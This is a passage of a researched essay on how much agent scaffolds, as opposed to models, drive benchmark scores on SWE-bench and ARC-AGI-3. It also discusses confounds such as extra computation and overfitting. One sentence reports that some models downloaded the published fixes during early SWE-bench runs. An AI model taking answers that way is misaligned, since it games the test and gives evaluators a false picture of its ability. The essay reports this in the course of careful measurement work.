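The two 34-point gaps need more caution. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so 34 points is 17 tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run for most of their evaluations, though chance alone would rarely produce a difference this big. The low score under the generalist scaffold, where GPT-5 fixed only 6 of the 50 bugs, is a more serious concern, because the gap could come from a bad scaffold lowering the score as easily as from a good one raising it.

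Later results on the full 500-task test make the second description more plausible. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, with two other developers' models above 96%. All three used mini-SWE-agent, the research program of about 100 lines. These models are newer than the ones in the table, so their scores are little evidence of how GPT-5 would have done with a simple scaffold. But they show that strong results on this kind of task don't require an elaborate scaffold, and a better one could add at most three points to Claude Opus 5's score.

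Some improvements come from removing parts of the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from Vercel, a web-hosting company, whose agent went from completing 80% of its test tasks to all of them after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues concede that the public examples can't isolate a cause, because different teams with different budgets built the scaffolds and changed many things at once. So they ran an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three models and three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold neither shortened the context nor retried failed tool calls. The improved scaffold did both. The full scaffold also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Each score in the table is an average of two runs.

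| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

In the table, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) averages 18.48 along the rows, where only the scaffold changes, and 2.37 down the columns, where only the model changes. Changing the scaffold therefore produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

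The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a programming leaderboard, and built three scaffolds to be very different. With one strong model, one weak model and three similar scaffolds, the same calculation would have shown a larger effect for the models than for the scaffolds. They say that 7.8 is not universal, and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. Within those limits, the experiment is a useful controlled case in which engineers gained more from working on the scaffold than they could have by switching between rival models.

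### When a scaffold helps one model and hurts another

In the table above, each better scaffold raised all three scores, but by different amounts. Moving from the improved scaffold to the full one added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Here the interaction was strong enough to change which model came first. GPT-5.4 led under the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 under the improved one and GLM-5.1 under the full one.

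Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of scaffolds and found that the models' ranking reversed in 6 of 9 cases. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts, so the count of six is probably too high.

In the leaderboard data, a scaffold's effect depends more on which model uses it. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that every model was cheaper to run and more accurate with a specialist scaffold than with the generalist one. On GAIA, a test of research questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, switching to a specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Across all the switches they examined, uniform and mixed effects were about equally common. On Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing test, Claude models did better with BrowserUse,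 while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

One can measure how far such a switch scrambles a ranking. Take every pair of models, and let *p* be the share of pairs that keep their order. Kendall's τ is the share that keep it minus the share that swap:

τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so the chance *p* that a model that beats another under the first scaffold also beats it under the second is about 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On SciCode, the ranking stayed mostly the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between the rankings under CORE-Agent and Claude Code was negative, but the leaderboard lists only four models under Claude Code, too few to conclude much. Other researchers have found rankings that stay stable across many scaffolds.

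*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds to check the prediction that weak models need a good scaffold and strong ones don't. Starace registered this prediction before collecting any data. The first scaffold let the model alternate freely between thinking and acting. The second had it write a complete plan before acting. The third had it serve as planner, worker and reviewer.

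The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Planning and reviewing helped the Claude models, but the three-role design gave no such advantage to GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among these models, the scaffold's effect depended more on the developer than on the model's ability.

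The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The free-running scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, so Starace can't attribute the whole difference to planning. But the direction of the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models will stop needing scaffolds.

Nobody has a good explanation of why a particular scaffold suits a particular model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some scaffolds work best on small budgets and others on large ones. They also speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adjusts Claude Code to fit Claude, though they can't confirm this from their data. If they are right, Claude Code helps Claude partly because Claude was trained to use it, and another company that copied the scaffold for its own model would not get that part of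 the benefit.

It is therefore risky to treat a better scaffold as a general improvement to AI. Gundlach and colleagues contrast scaffolds with advances such as flash attention, a faster way to do one of a model's main calculations, which helps nearly every model in much the same way. How much a scaffold helps depends on the model and the task. An engineer who finds that a new trimming rule lets an agent complete 20% more tasks knows this only for the model and tasks tested, and has to measure again when the next model arrives.

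## Are scaffold gains new ability, or extra computation and faulty comparison?

An agent that completes 20% more tasks after a change to its trimming rule may not have become better at programming. There are three other possible explanations, and each needs a different control. The new rule may keep each conversation going longer, giving the model more tries at each bug. The old rule may have had a fault, such as throwing away error messages, that any repair would have fixed. Or the engineer may have tried thirty rules on the same tasks and kept the one that happened to suit those tasks.

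### Extra computation

Repetition alone can produce a large gain. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 40% of attempts. A new scaffold lets it try three times, runs the project's tests after each attempt, and keeps a version that passes. If the attempts are independent and the tests never approve a wrong fix, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784

The score has nearly doubled, although each attempt is as likely to fail as before. The control is a matched-budget comparison, in which the old scaffold also gets three attempts and the same tests to choose among them. If the old scaffold then reaches 78% too, the new scaffold's other features didn't contribute to the gain.

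*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues for this control when a program, not an engineer, revises the scaffold by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) applied it to several such programs. On the CREATE test, a program called Meta-Harness had raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score, and a baseline with the same amount of computation recovered 49% of the gain. With a small Qwen model, the baseline scored higher than the revised scaffold. For another program, AHE, extra computation accounted for 75% of the gain.

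Matching scaffolds' token budgets after the runs are finished can mislead. Liu and Han ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 programming tasks, and it solved about 83% of them under each of three scaffolds. They then counted every attempt in which the model wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. The scores fell to 54%, 49% and 34%, with different drops because the model usually wrote more under some scaffolds than under others. None of the attempts had run under a real limit, so nothing had pushed the model to write less. It is safer to match budgets by giving more tokens to the scaffold that uses fewer than by cutting off the one that uses more.

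### A badly connected baseline

To run a scaffold on a test, you need an adapter, which is code that gives the scaffold the tasks and collects its answers. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which five scaffolds using the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. One of the scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference of 54.3 points, or about twice the largest gap between scaffolds. Anyone who compared a rival scaffold with the 19.1% version would have reported a very large improvement.

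Checking whether a scaffold has added ability requires finding out why the baseline failed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) examines an automated search that seemed to have improved the scaffold of a small model tuned on the biology of ageing. The original scaffold let the model reason within a tight token limit. The search added a second call, with reasoning switched off, for cases where the model ran out of tokens. The gain held up on new questions. But in a later check, the model under the original settings gave no readable answer to any of the 556 questions. Switching reasoning off from the start worked about as well and used less than half the tokens. The program had also been putting the correct answers into the prompt by mistake, and repeating the test could not reveal this because it happened every time.

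Xu and Chen then ran four studies with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed in advance. In the first two, they compared reasoning within 512 tokens with answering directly within 1,500, and split the gain in accuracy into three parts:

gain = V + B − L

*V* counts correct answers to questions with a readable answer only in the new setting. *B* is the change in correct answers to questions with readable answers in both settings, and *L* counts correct answers lost on questions with a readable answer only in the old setting. Each is divided by the total number of questions. For SmolLM3-3B on school mathematics problems, the result in percentage points was 19.7 − 3.6 − 5.3 = 10.8. The score rose even though the model did slightly worse on questions with readable answers in both settings. Newly readable answers explained most of the gain in 7 of 12 combinations of model and test, and the other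 5 showed no gain.

Larger models can have the same problem. Xu and Chen cite Tomar's work with coding agents and a frontier model. In that work, raising an output limit and making three other changes recovered about 90% of the best gain from an automated search.

### Tuning to the test

If someone revises a scaffold many times on the same tasks, some of the gain will be luck. Researchers usually control for this by testing the scaffold on held-back tasks that played no part in the revision. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, gains on held-back tasks were generally smaller, and in four settings the revised scaffold did worse than the original. Most of the gain on a test of household tasks and a test of mathematics came from overfitting, meaning it was specific to the tasks used to revise the scaffold. On SWE-bench, more of the gain carried over to held-back tasks. According to Xu and Chen, Ding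 and colleagues attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra computation across 21 settings with clear gains, which leaves about a third not attributed to either.

A higher score on held-back tasks does not always show new ability. In Xu and Chen's second study, a program called GEPA rewrote the prompt of Qwen3-14B for questions about ageing and survival. Accuracy on held-back questions rose from 20% to 54%, but always giving the best fixed answer would also have scored 54%. With the new prompt, the model answered "Yes" to at least 94% of the survival questions. "Yes" was correct as often among the held-back questions as among those used to rewrite the prompt, so the held-back questions could not expose the problem, but the comparison with a fixed answer did.

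The same method also produced a gain that passed both checks. In the third study, two small models classified sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. GEPA's prompts raised their accuracy on held-back questions by 12 to 17 points, to at least 14 points above what always giving the best single answer would score. The weights and token limit stayed the same. A scaffold can therefore make an unchanged model substantially better at a task, at least when the model is small and the original prompt is bare.

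### Running the same scaffold again

Even a fair comparison can mislead, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing scaffolds with the effect of running the same scaffold twice. They ran seven models under Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) on SWE-bench Verified. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

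On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% when switching scaffolds, 13% when rerunning the same scaffold, and 26% when switching models. Averaged over the seven models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points. On the larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

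One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and the lead appeared in both runs.

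The more consistent difference in Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* was in cost. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost three times as much under Claude Code as under OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks with a year-old version of Claude Code and 35 or 36 with the current version, which cost more than twice as much. A year of engineering made no large difference to success on these tasks, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

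In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 642 programming tasks with three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They had repaired or discarded many faulty tasks from the original test. The table shows the share of tasks solved under mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with more tools, with ranges calculated before rounding.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range |
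|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

In the same study, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between individual attempts.

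All nine combinations solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for models or scaffolds to make a difference. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model contributes less than 3% of an agent's ability. The ratio of the two effects is more informative, and models had about nine times the effect of scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds had 7.8 times the effect of models, but they had chosen similar models and very different scaffolds. The nine combinations here included one model, Inkling, that was clearly weaker than the other two, and three scaffolds that all worked well.

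The scaffolds again differed more in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three.

### Why other comparisons find large gaps

These results don't contradict the 34-point gaps on the public leaderboard, because the comparisons differ in several ways.

One is the range of scaffolds. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are mature programs whose developers have already fixed the worst faults, so rougher scaffolds have more room to improve.

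Strong models also leave less to gain, as when Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 under Claude Code.

Budgets matter because a scaffold helps most when resources are scarce. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model with a 20,000-token window. Dan and colleagues gave their models million-token windows, which left much less need for trimming context.

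The type of task may matter most. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to estimate how well two scaffolds agree on which models are better. With many tasks, their measure is approximately

agreement = M / (M + I)

where *M* is the variance between models that persists whatever the scaffold, and *I* is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.15, *I* is more than five times *M*. At 0.85, it is about a sixth of *M*.

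These estimates are rough, since each test had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Agreement can also be high even when scaffolds have a large effect, because a scaffold that raised every model's score by 20 points would leave their order unchanged.

Still, it makes sense that web browsing depends more on the scaffold than programming does. When programming, a model with a shell can search, edit and test code by typing commands. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, Claude Opus 5 used the shell instead and solved 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in one run and 37 in another, no fewer than before. On the web, the scaffold determines whether the model gets a screenshot, a list of buttons or the page's raw code, and the model can't easily work around a bad choice.

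### Is extra thinking a mental improvement?

Someone could object that extra computation doesn't rule out new ability. If a scaffold gets a model to think for twice as long, and the model then solves problems it couldn't solve before, perhaps its thinking has improved.

A student given six hours for a three-hour exam will probably score higher without knowing any more about the subject, but one who scores higher in the same three hours by learning to check each answer has become better at exams. We can distinguish these two kinds of gain in a model by giving it the same amount of computation with and without the scaffold. Extra computation explained about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain on CREATE, so that gain seems to have been a mixture of the two.

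The objection is stronger when a scaffold lets a model use computation that it could not have used otherwise, as compaction does. Without compaction, as in mini-SWE-agent, a bigger budget doesn't help once the context window is full. A full window ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hardest tasks under that scaffold. But the other two scaffolds, which have compaction, solved only 3 of those 11 tasks between them, so most of the failures probably had another cause.

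More thinking doesn't reliably help either. Liu and Han switched off the written reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another small model. Its score fell by 11 points under mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 and 3 points under Claude Code and OpenCode, gains within the range of chance. Under those two scaffolds the model took more steps instead, so running commands may have replaced some of the reasoning. In Dan and colleagues' data, the typical failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. This shows that agents often use many tokens and still fail, but not that the extra tokens do harm, because hard tasks take longer.

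For self-improvement, the main problem with extra computation is that it's needed again on every task. If each gain doubles the number of tokens used per task, ten gains multiply it by 1,024. With Pi, Kimi K3 scored nearly the same as with mini-SWE-agent but used half the tokens, and an engineer could use the saved tokens for a second attempt at every task. A scaffold that only reduces an agent's token use could therefore contribute more to *k*, the multiplication factor, than one that raises its score by using more tokens.

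## What did the ARC-AGI-3 results show about model and scaffold?

Strong models solve nearly every task on some well-known programming tests, so a scaffold can add little to their scores. A scaffold can make a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. On some of these games, the same model has scored close to 0% with one scaffold and close to 100% with another.

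Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many moves the player needs. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished it on their first attempt:

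level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an AI that finishes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves.

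Anyone can play the 25 public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier. It uses 55 semi-private games for official scores and keeps another 55 for a competition. Scores on the public games are therefore not comparable with official scores. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%.

### Why ARC Prize avoided special scaffolds

ARC Prize wanted to know how well a model handles a game that nobody has prepared it for, but a scaffold can contain a lot of preparation. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. Engineers can also help in less obvious ways, such as writing hints about what such games tend to involve or choosing tools that suit them, and the score then partly measures the engineers' work.

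François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued in 2017 that intelligence lies mostly outside the brain. But he thinks a general AI should be able to face a new task without special help, because ordinary people can.

ARC Prize supported this policy with an experiment. It let outside researchers build scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither was among the three games the researchers had, though The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar. Because the scaffold helped greatly with one new game and not at all with another, these results support a weaker claim than ARC Prize's conclusion that such gains don't carry over to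 unseen games.

In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user compared the ban on scaffolds to banning chain of thought on the first ARC-AGI test. ARC Prize expects the most general scaffold ideas to end up inside the models.

A model can't play without a scaffold, because some program has to show it the grid and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's own program, now called the Standard harness, also had to set how much the model could see of its earlier moves, which turned out to matter a great deal.

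### What the Standard scaffold threw away

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play to two features of the scaffold. One is that it keeps the grid and Sol's replies but deletes the private reasoning Sol writes before each reply. Suppose that on move 10 Sol presses a key, a block turns, and Sol reasons that the block has to match a shape in the corner. It replies with its next move and perhaps a short note. On move 11, Sol can still see that it pressed the key and that the block turned, but its theory about the corner is gone, so it has to work out the game again.

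The scaffold also removes the oldest turns once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only 42 grids fit, while a game can last hundreds of moves. By move 60, Sol can no longer see what happened on move 10, and it has lost its theory too unless it kept copying it into its replies.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, and compaction replaces old turns with a summary. In OpenAI's own runs on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the 30.2% is an official score, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Sol's official score was 7.8%.

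*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when losing old turns harms a model's performance. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, did 200 short tasks that required a fact from earlier on. With the whole history, it got all 200 right. With the old turns cut, it still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 if it could not, which is no better than guessing among the ten options. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can often recover a lost rule by repeating an experiment, but each repeat uses up moves and lowers the score.

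Lencevicius then changed ARC Prize's scaffold one part at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. By then, ARC Prize also had a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which uses the context features that each model's developer supplies.

| What happens to old turns | Prompt invites notes? | Earlier reasoning sent back? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
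| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the two scaffolds without any retained reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, but sending the model's earlier reasoning back to it more than made up for the loss. The model seems to need a lasting record of what it has worked out, though that record can take more than one form.

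These figures are shaky because each average uses one run per game, and two runs of the Standard scaffold on the same game scored 58 and 18. The average in the third row would have been 49.7 with an earlier run that Lencevicius replaced. He also picked games where the Provider Adapter was already known to help.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's better score was cheaper

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with both scaffolds. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For Astra, the Provider Adapter means retained reasoning and compaction.

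| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

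The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, partly because a model that has access to its earlier reasoning doesn't have to produce it again. ARC Prize looked at 167 cases, from public and semi-private games, that Astra solved with both scaffolds, and found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Better play also ends a game sooner, whereas a model that is stuck keeps costing money until it runs out of moves. This probably explains why, under the Standard scaffold, Astra cost less at maximum effort than with no reasoning, even though it reasoned longer before each move.

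Dropping old turns can also raise the price per token. Providers charge less for input when their servers can reuse computation from the previous prompt. Removing the oldest turns changes the beginning of the prompt, which loses much of that discount. In Lencevicius's tests with gpt-6-luna, the discount applied to 94% of input tokens with the full history and 48% with the shortened one. The shortened version cost about three to four times as much despite using fewer tokens. ARC Prize does not report how much of Astra's saving came from each of these causes.

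The bottom row of the table is the most surprising. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction, which fits Lencevicius's finding that summaries can account for much of the improvement.

Astra's results show that the model also had a large effect. Under the Standard scaffold, the official score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually compact and precise visible notes, in a shorthand it invented for each game, so it may have got more out of the same limited memory. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes a change of model with a change of scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made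 this comparison.

Even the comparison between 7.8% and 62.7% may be affected by a difference in prompts. The Standard scaffold cut the history at 175,000 characters in both July and September, but its prompt changed between April and 21 September. The April prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, while the 21 September version invites the model to include any context it chooses to carry forward. It is unclear when ARC Prize made this change, so Sol and Astra may have had different prompts. This could affect their scores, since the same invitation raised success with a shortened history from 7.5% to 28.5% in Lencevicius's memory tests.

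In the spring, ARC Prize planned to keep scaffolds out of its official scores. After OpenAI's July results, Chollet said general settings open to every customer were acceptable but scaffolds built for the benchmark were not. ARC Prize now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side. It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, despite the 99.9% score.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

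Other teams reached similar scores with scaffolds that do much more than preserve the model's context. Their results are self-reported and cover only the public games.

The most informative result comes from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its scaffold has the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and a move. The scaffold runs this program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions so the model can correct the program. A search tool then tries out sequences of moves inside the program, where mistakes don't affect the real game. The scaffold plays the chosen sequence in the real game and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

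| Model | ARC Prize's basic scaffold | Developer's coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | at most 20.2% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum effort) | at most 20.2% | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | at most 20.2% | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, already let the model run programs and keep notes. The last two columns therefore show what Schema's way of working adds with the same model and games. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema on the ten hardest games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a prose description lowered this to 58.8%, and continuing to play after failed predictions lowered it to 52.4%.

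NVIDIA reported a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 in an agent called AVO, which finished all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against treating the rise from Opus 5's 30% to 100% as AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed. The two scores also come from different games.

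A scaffold may not need an elaborate design. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold with ordinary coding tools and a log of the game, in which Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. That scaffold builds on *PRO-LONG* (2026), a scaffold from the researchers behind the Duke design. PRO-LONG came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier scaffolds while using about a fifth as many tokens.

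It is uncertain how well these scaffolds would do on the semi-private games, because their builders could study the public games freely and the public games are easier. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), a competition in which small open models play hidden games, one winner found that results on the public games predicted the final score poorly. The top team, Tufa Labs, found that its model did worse with hand-made tools and better when allowed to improvise.

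### Three kinds of gain

Some of the gains in these results came from task knowledge that people supplied, some from removing a handicap, and some from supplying a general working method. These three kinds of gain have different implications for whether a better scaffold improves an AI's mind or only its tools.

ARC Prize's replay program is the purest case of task knowledge, because it wins every public game but would be useless on a new one. The knowledge can also come from another AI. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. In both cases the player has received answers to particular problems, which has little bearing on whether a scaffold is part of an AI's mind or a tool it uses.

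Retained reasoning and compaction removed a handicap, at least if a model's normal setup is the one its developer trains and sells it with. ARC Prize can reply that the model could write down anything worth keeping, and that its human testers had no scratch pad. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and AI received identical information. But the testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while the model's reasoning, when not retained, was discarded after each move.

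This kind of gain bears on where an AI's mind ends. The model produces the reasoning, but a record outside the weights has to hold it from one move to the next. That record is closer to short-term memory, which in a person belongs to the brain, than to a word processor, which saves a writer some typing. But the gain is a poor model for self-improvement, because it came from no longer deleting the reasoning, a change engineers can make only once.

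Schema mainly supplied a general method of stating a theory exactly, testing it against all the evidence, and planning before acting. The method also applies beyond ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. Schema's exact checks suit games with fixed rules and might help less where outcomes are noisy.

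A method like this counts as know-how on Yudkowsky's ladder, one rung below the brain's own algorithms. Humans have improved their know-how too, so gains of this kind have a precedent. But Schema also supplied a search tool, which goes beyond know-how. On one game level, Claude Opus 4.8 had written a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded so far. It took 233 moves to finish the level when it planned its route by hand, and 65 when it used the search tool. The model had a working theory of the game in both cases, and ordinary search code found the shorter route.

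## What can a model with tools do that the same model cannot do alone?

Perhaps Claude Opus 4.8 could have found the shorter route without search code by thinking for longer. That depends on how much a network can calculate on its own, and how much more it can calculate by writing out its steps.

### How many steps fit into one token?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each work on the output of the layer below. A layer does a huge number of calculations at once, but the layers run one after another. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 sequential stages of calculation for each token, however hard the question is.

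Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. The model gets a list of swaps, such as "second with fifth", and has to give the final order. The obvious method is to do one swap at a time, but a long list has more swaps than the model has layers. Written reasoning solves this problem because the model can write down the order after each swap and use that text as input for the next. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits how many calculations a model can do in a row without written steps, and *T* written steps raise that limit to about *T*.

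Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about this.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what shallow circuits can compute |
| About log *n* | Still at most what shallow circuits can compute |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
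| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A circuit here is a network of simple gates (and, or, not, majority vote). It is shallow if the longest path from input to output stays the same length however long the input gets. The results assume that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers grows with log *n*. The result in the third row also assumes a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens.

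Most theorists believe that shallow circuits are weaker than polynomial-time computers, but nobody has proved it. The results in the more powerful rows show only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that training may not find them.

The first row also doesn't rule out any particular list of swaps. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,024 swaps in ten rounds, which 100 layers might manage. Real models do far worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 steps in one turn, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

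### A thousand swaps in prose and in code

Writing the order of the cups after each of 1,000 swaps takes perhaps 15 tokens a line, or 15,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. The greater danger is a slip. If each line is correct with probability *p*, and the model never corrects itself, the number of lines it can write before its chance of a perfect record falls to *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

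With *p* at 99%, the chance falls to one half after 69 lines. For an even chance of getting all 1,000 lines right, the model needs *p* above 99.93%, or fewer than one mistake in about 1,440 lines. Sinha and colleagues, who use this formula, found that real models can do worse than it predicts. Models that answered directly made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, though reasoning models did not.

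The model could check each line and redo the ones that fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that retries help only with lines that the check rejects. If the check accepts a wrong line, later steps inherit the error. In their worst case, where later steps never repair an error, a 95% chance that all 1,000 lines are correct requires that fewer than about one in 19,500 accepted lines be wrong.

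With a tool that runs Python, the model can write this instead:

```
cups = list("ABCDE")
for line in open("swaps.txt"):
    i, j = map(int, line.split())
    cups[i], cups[j] = cups[j], cups[i]
print(cups)
```

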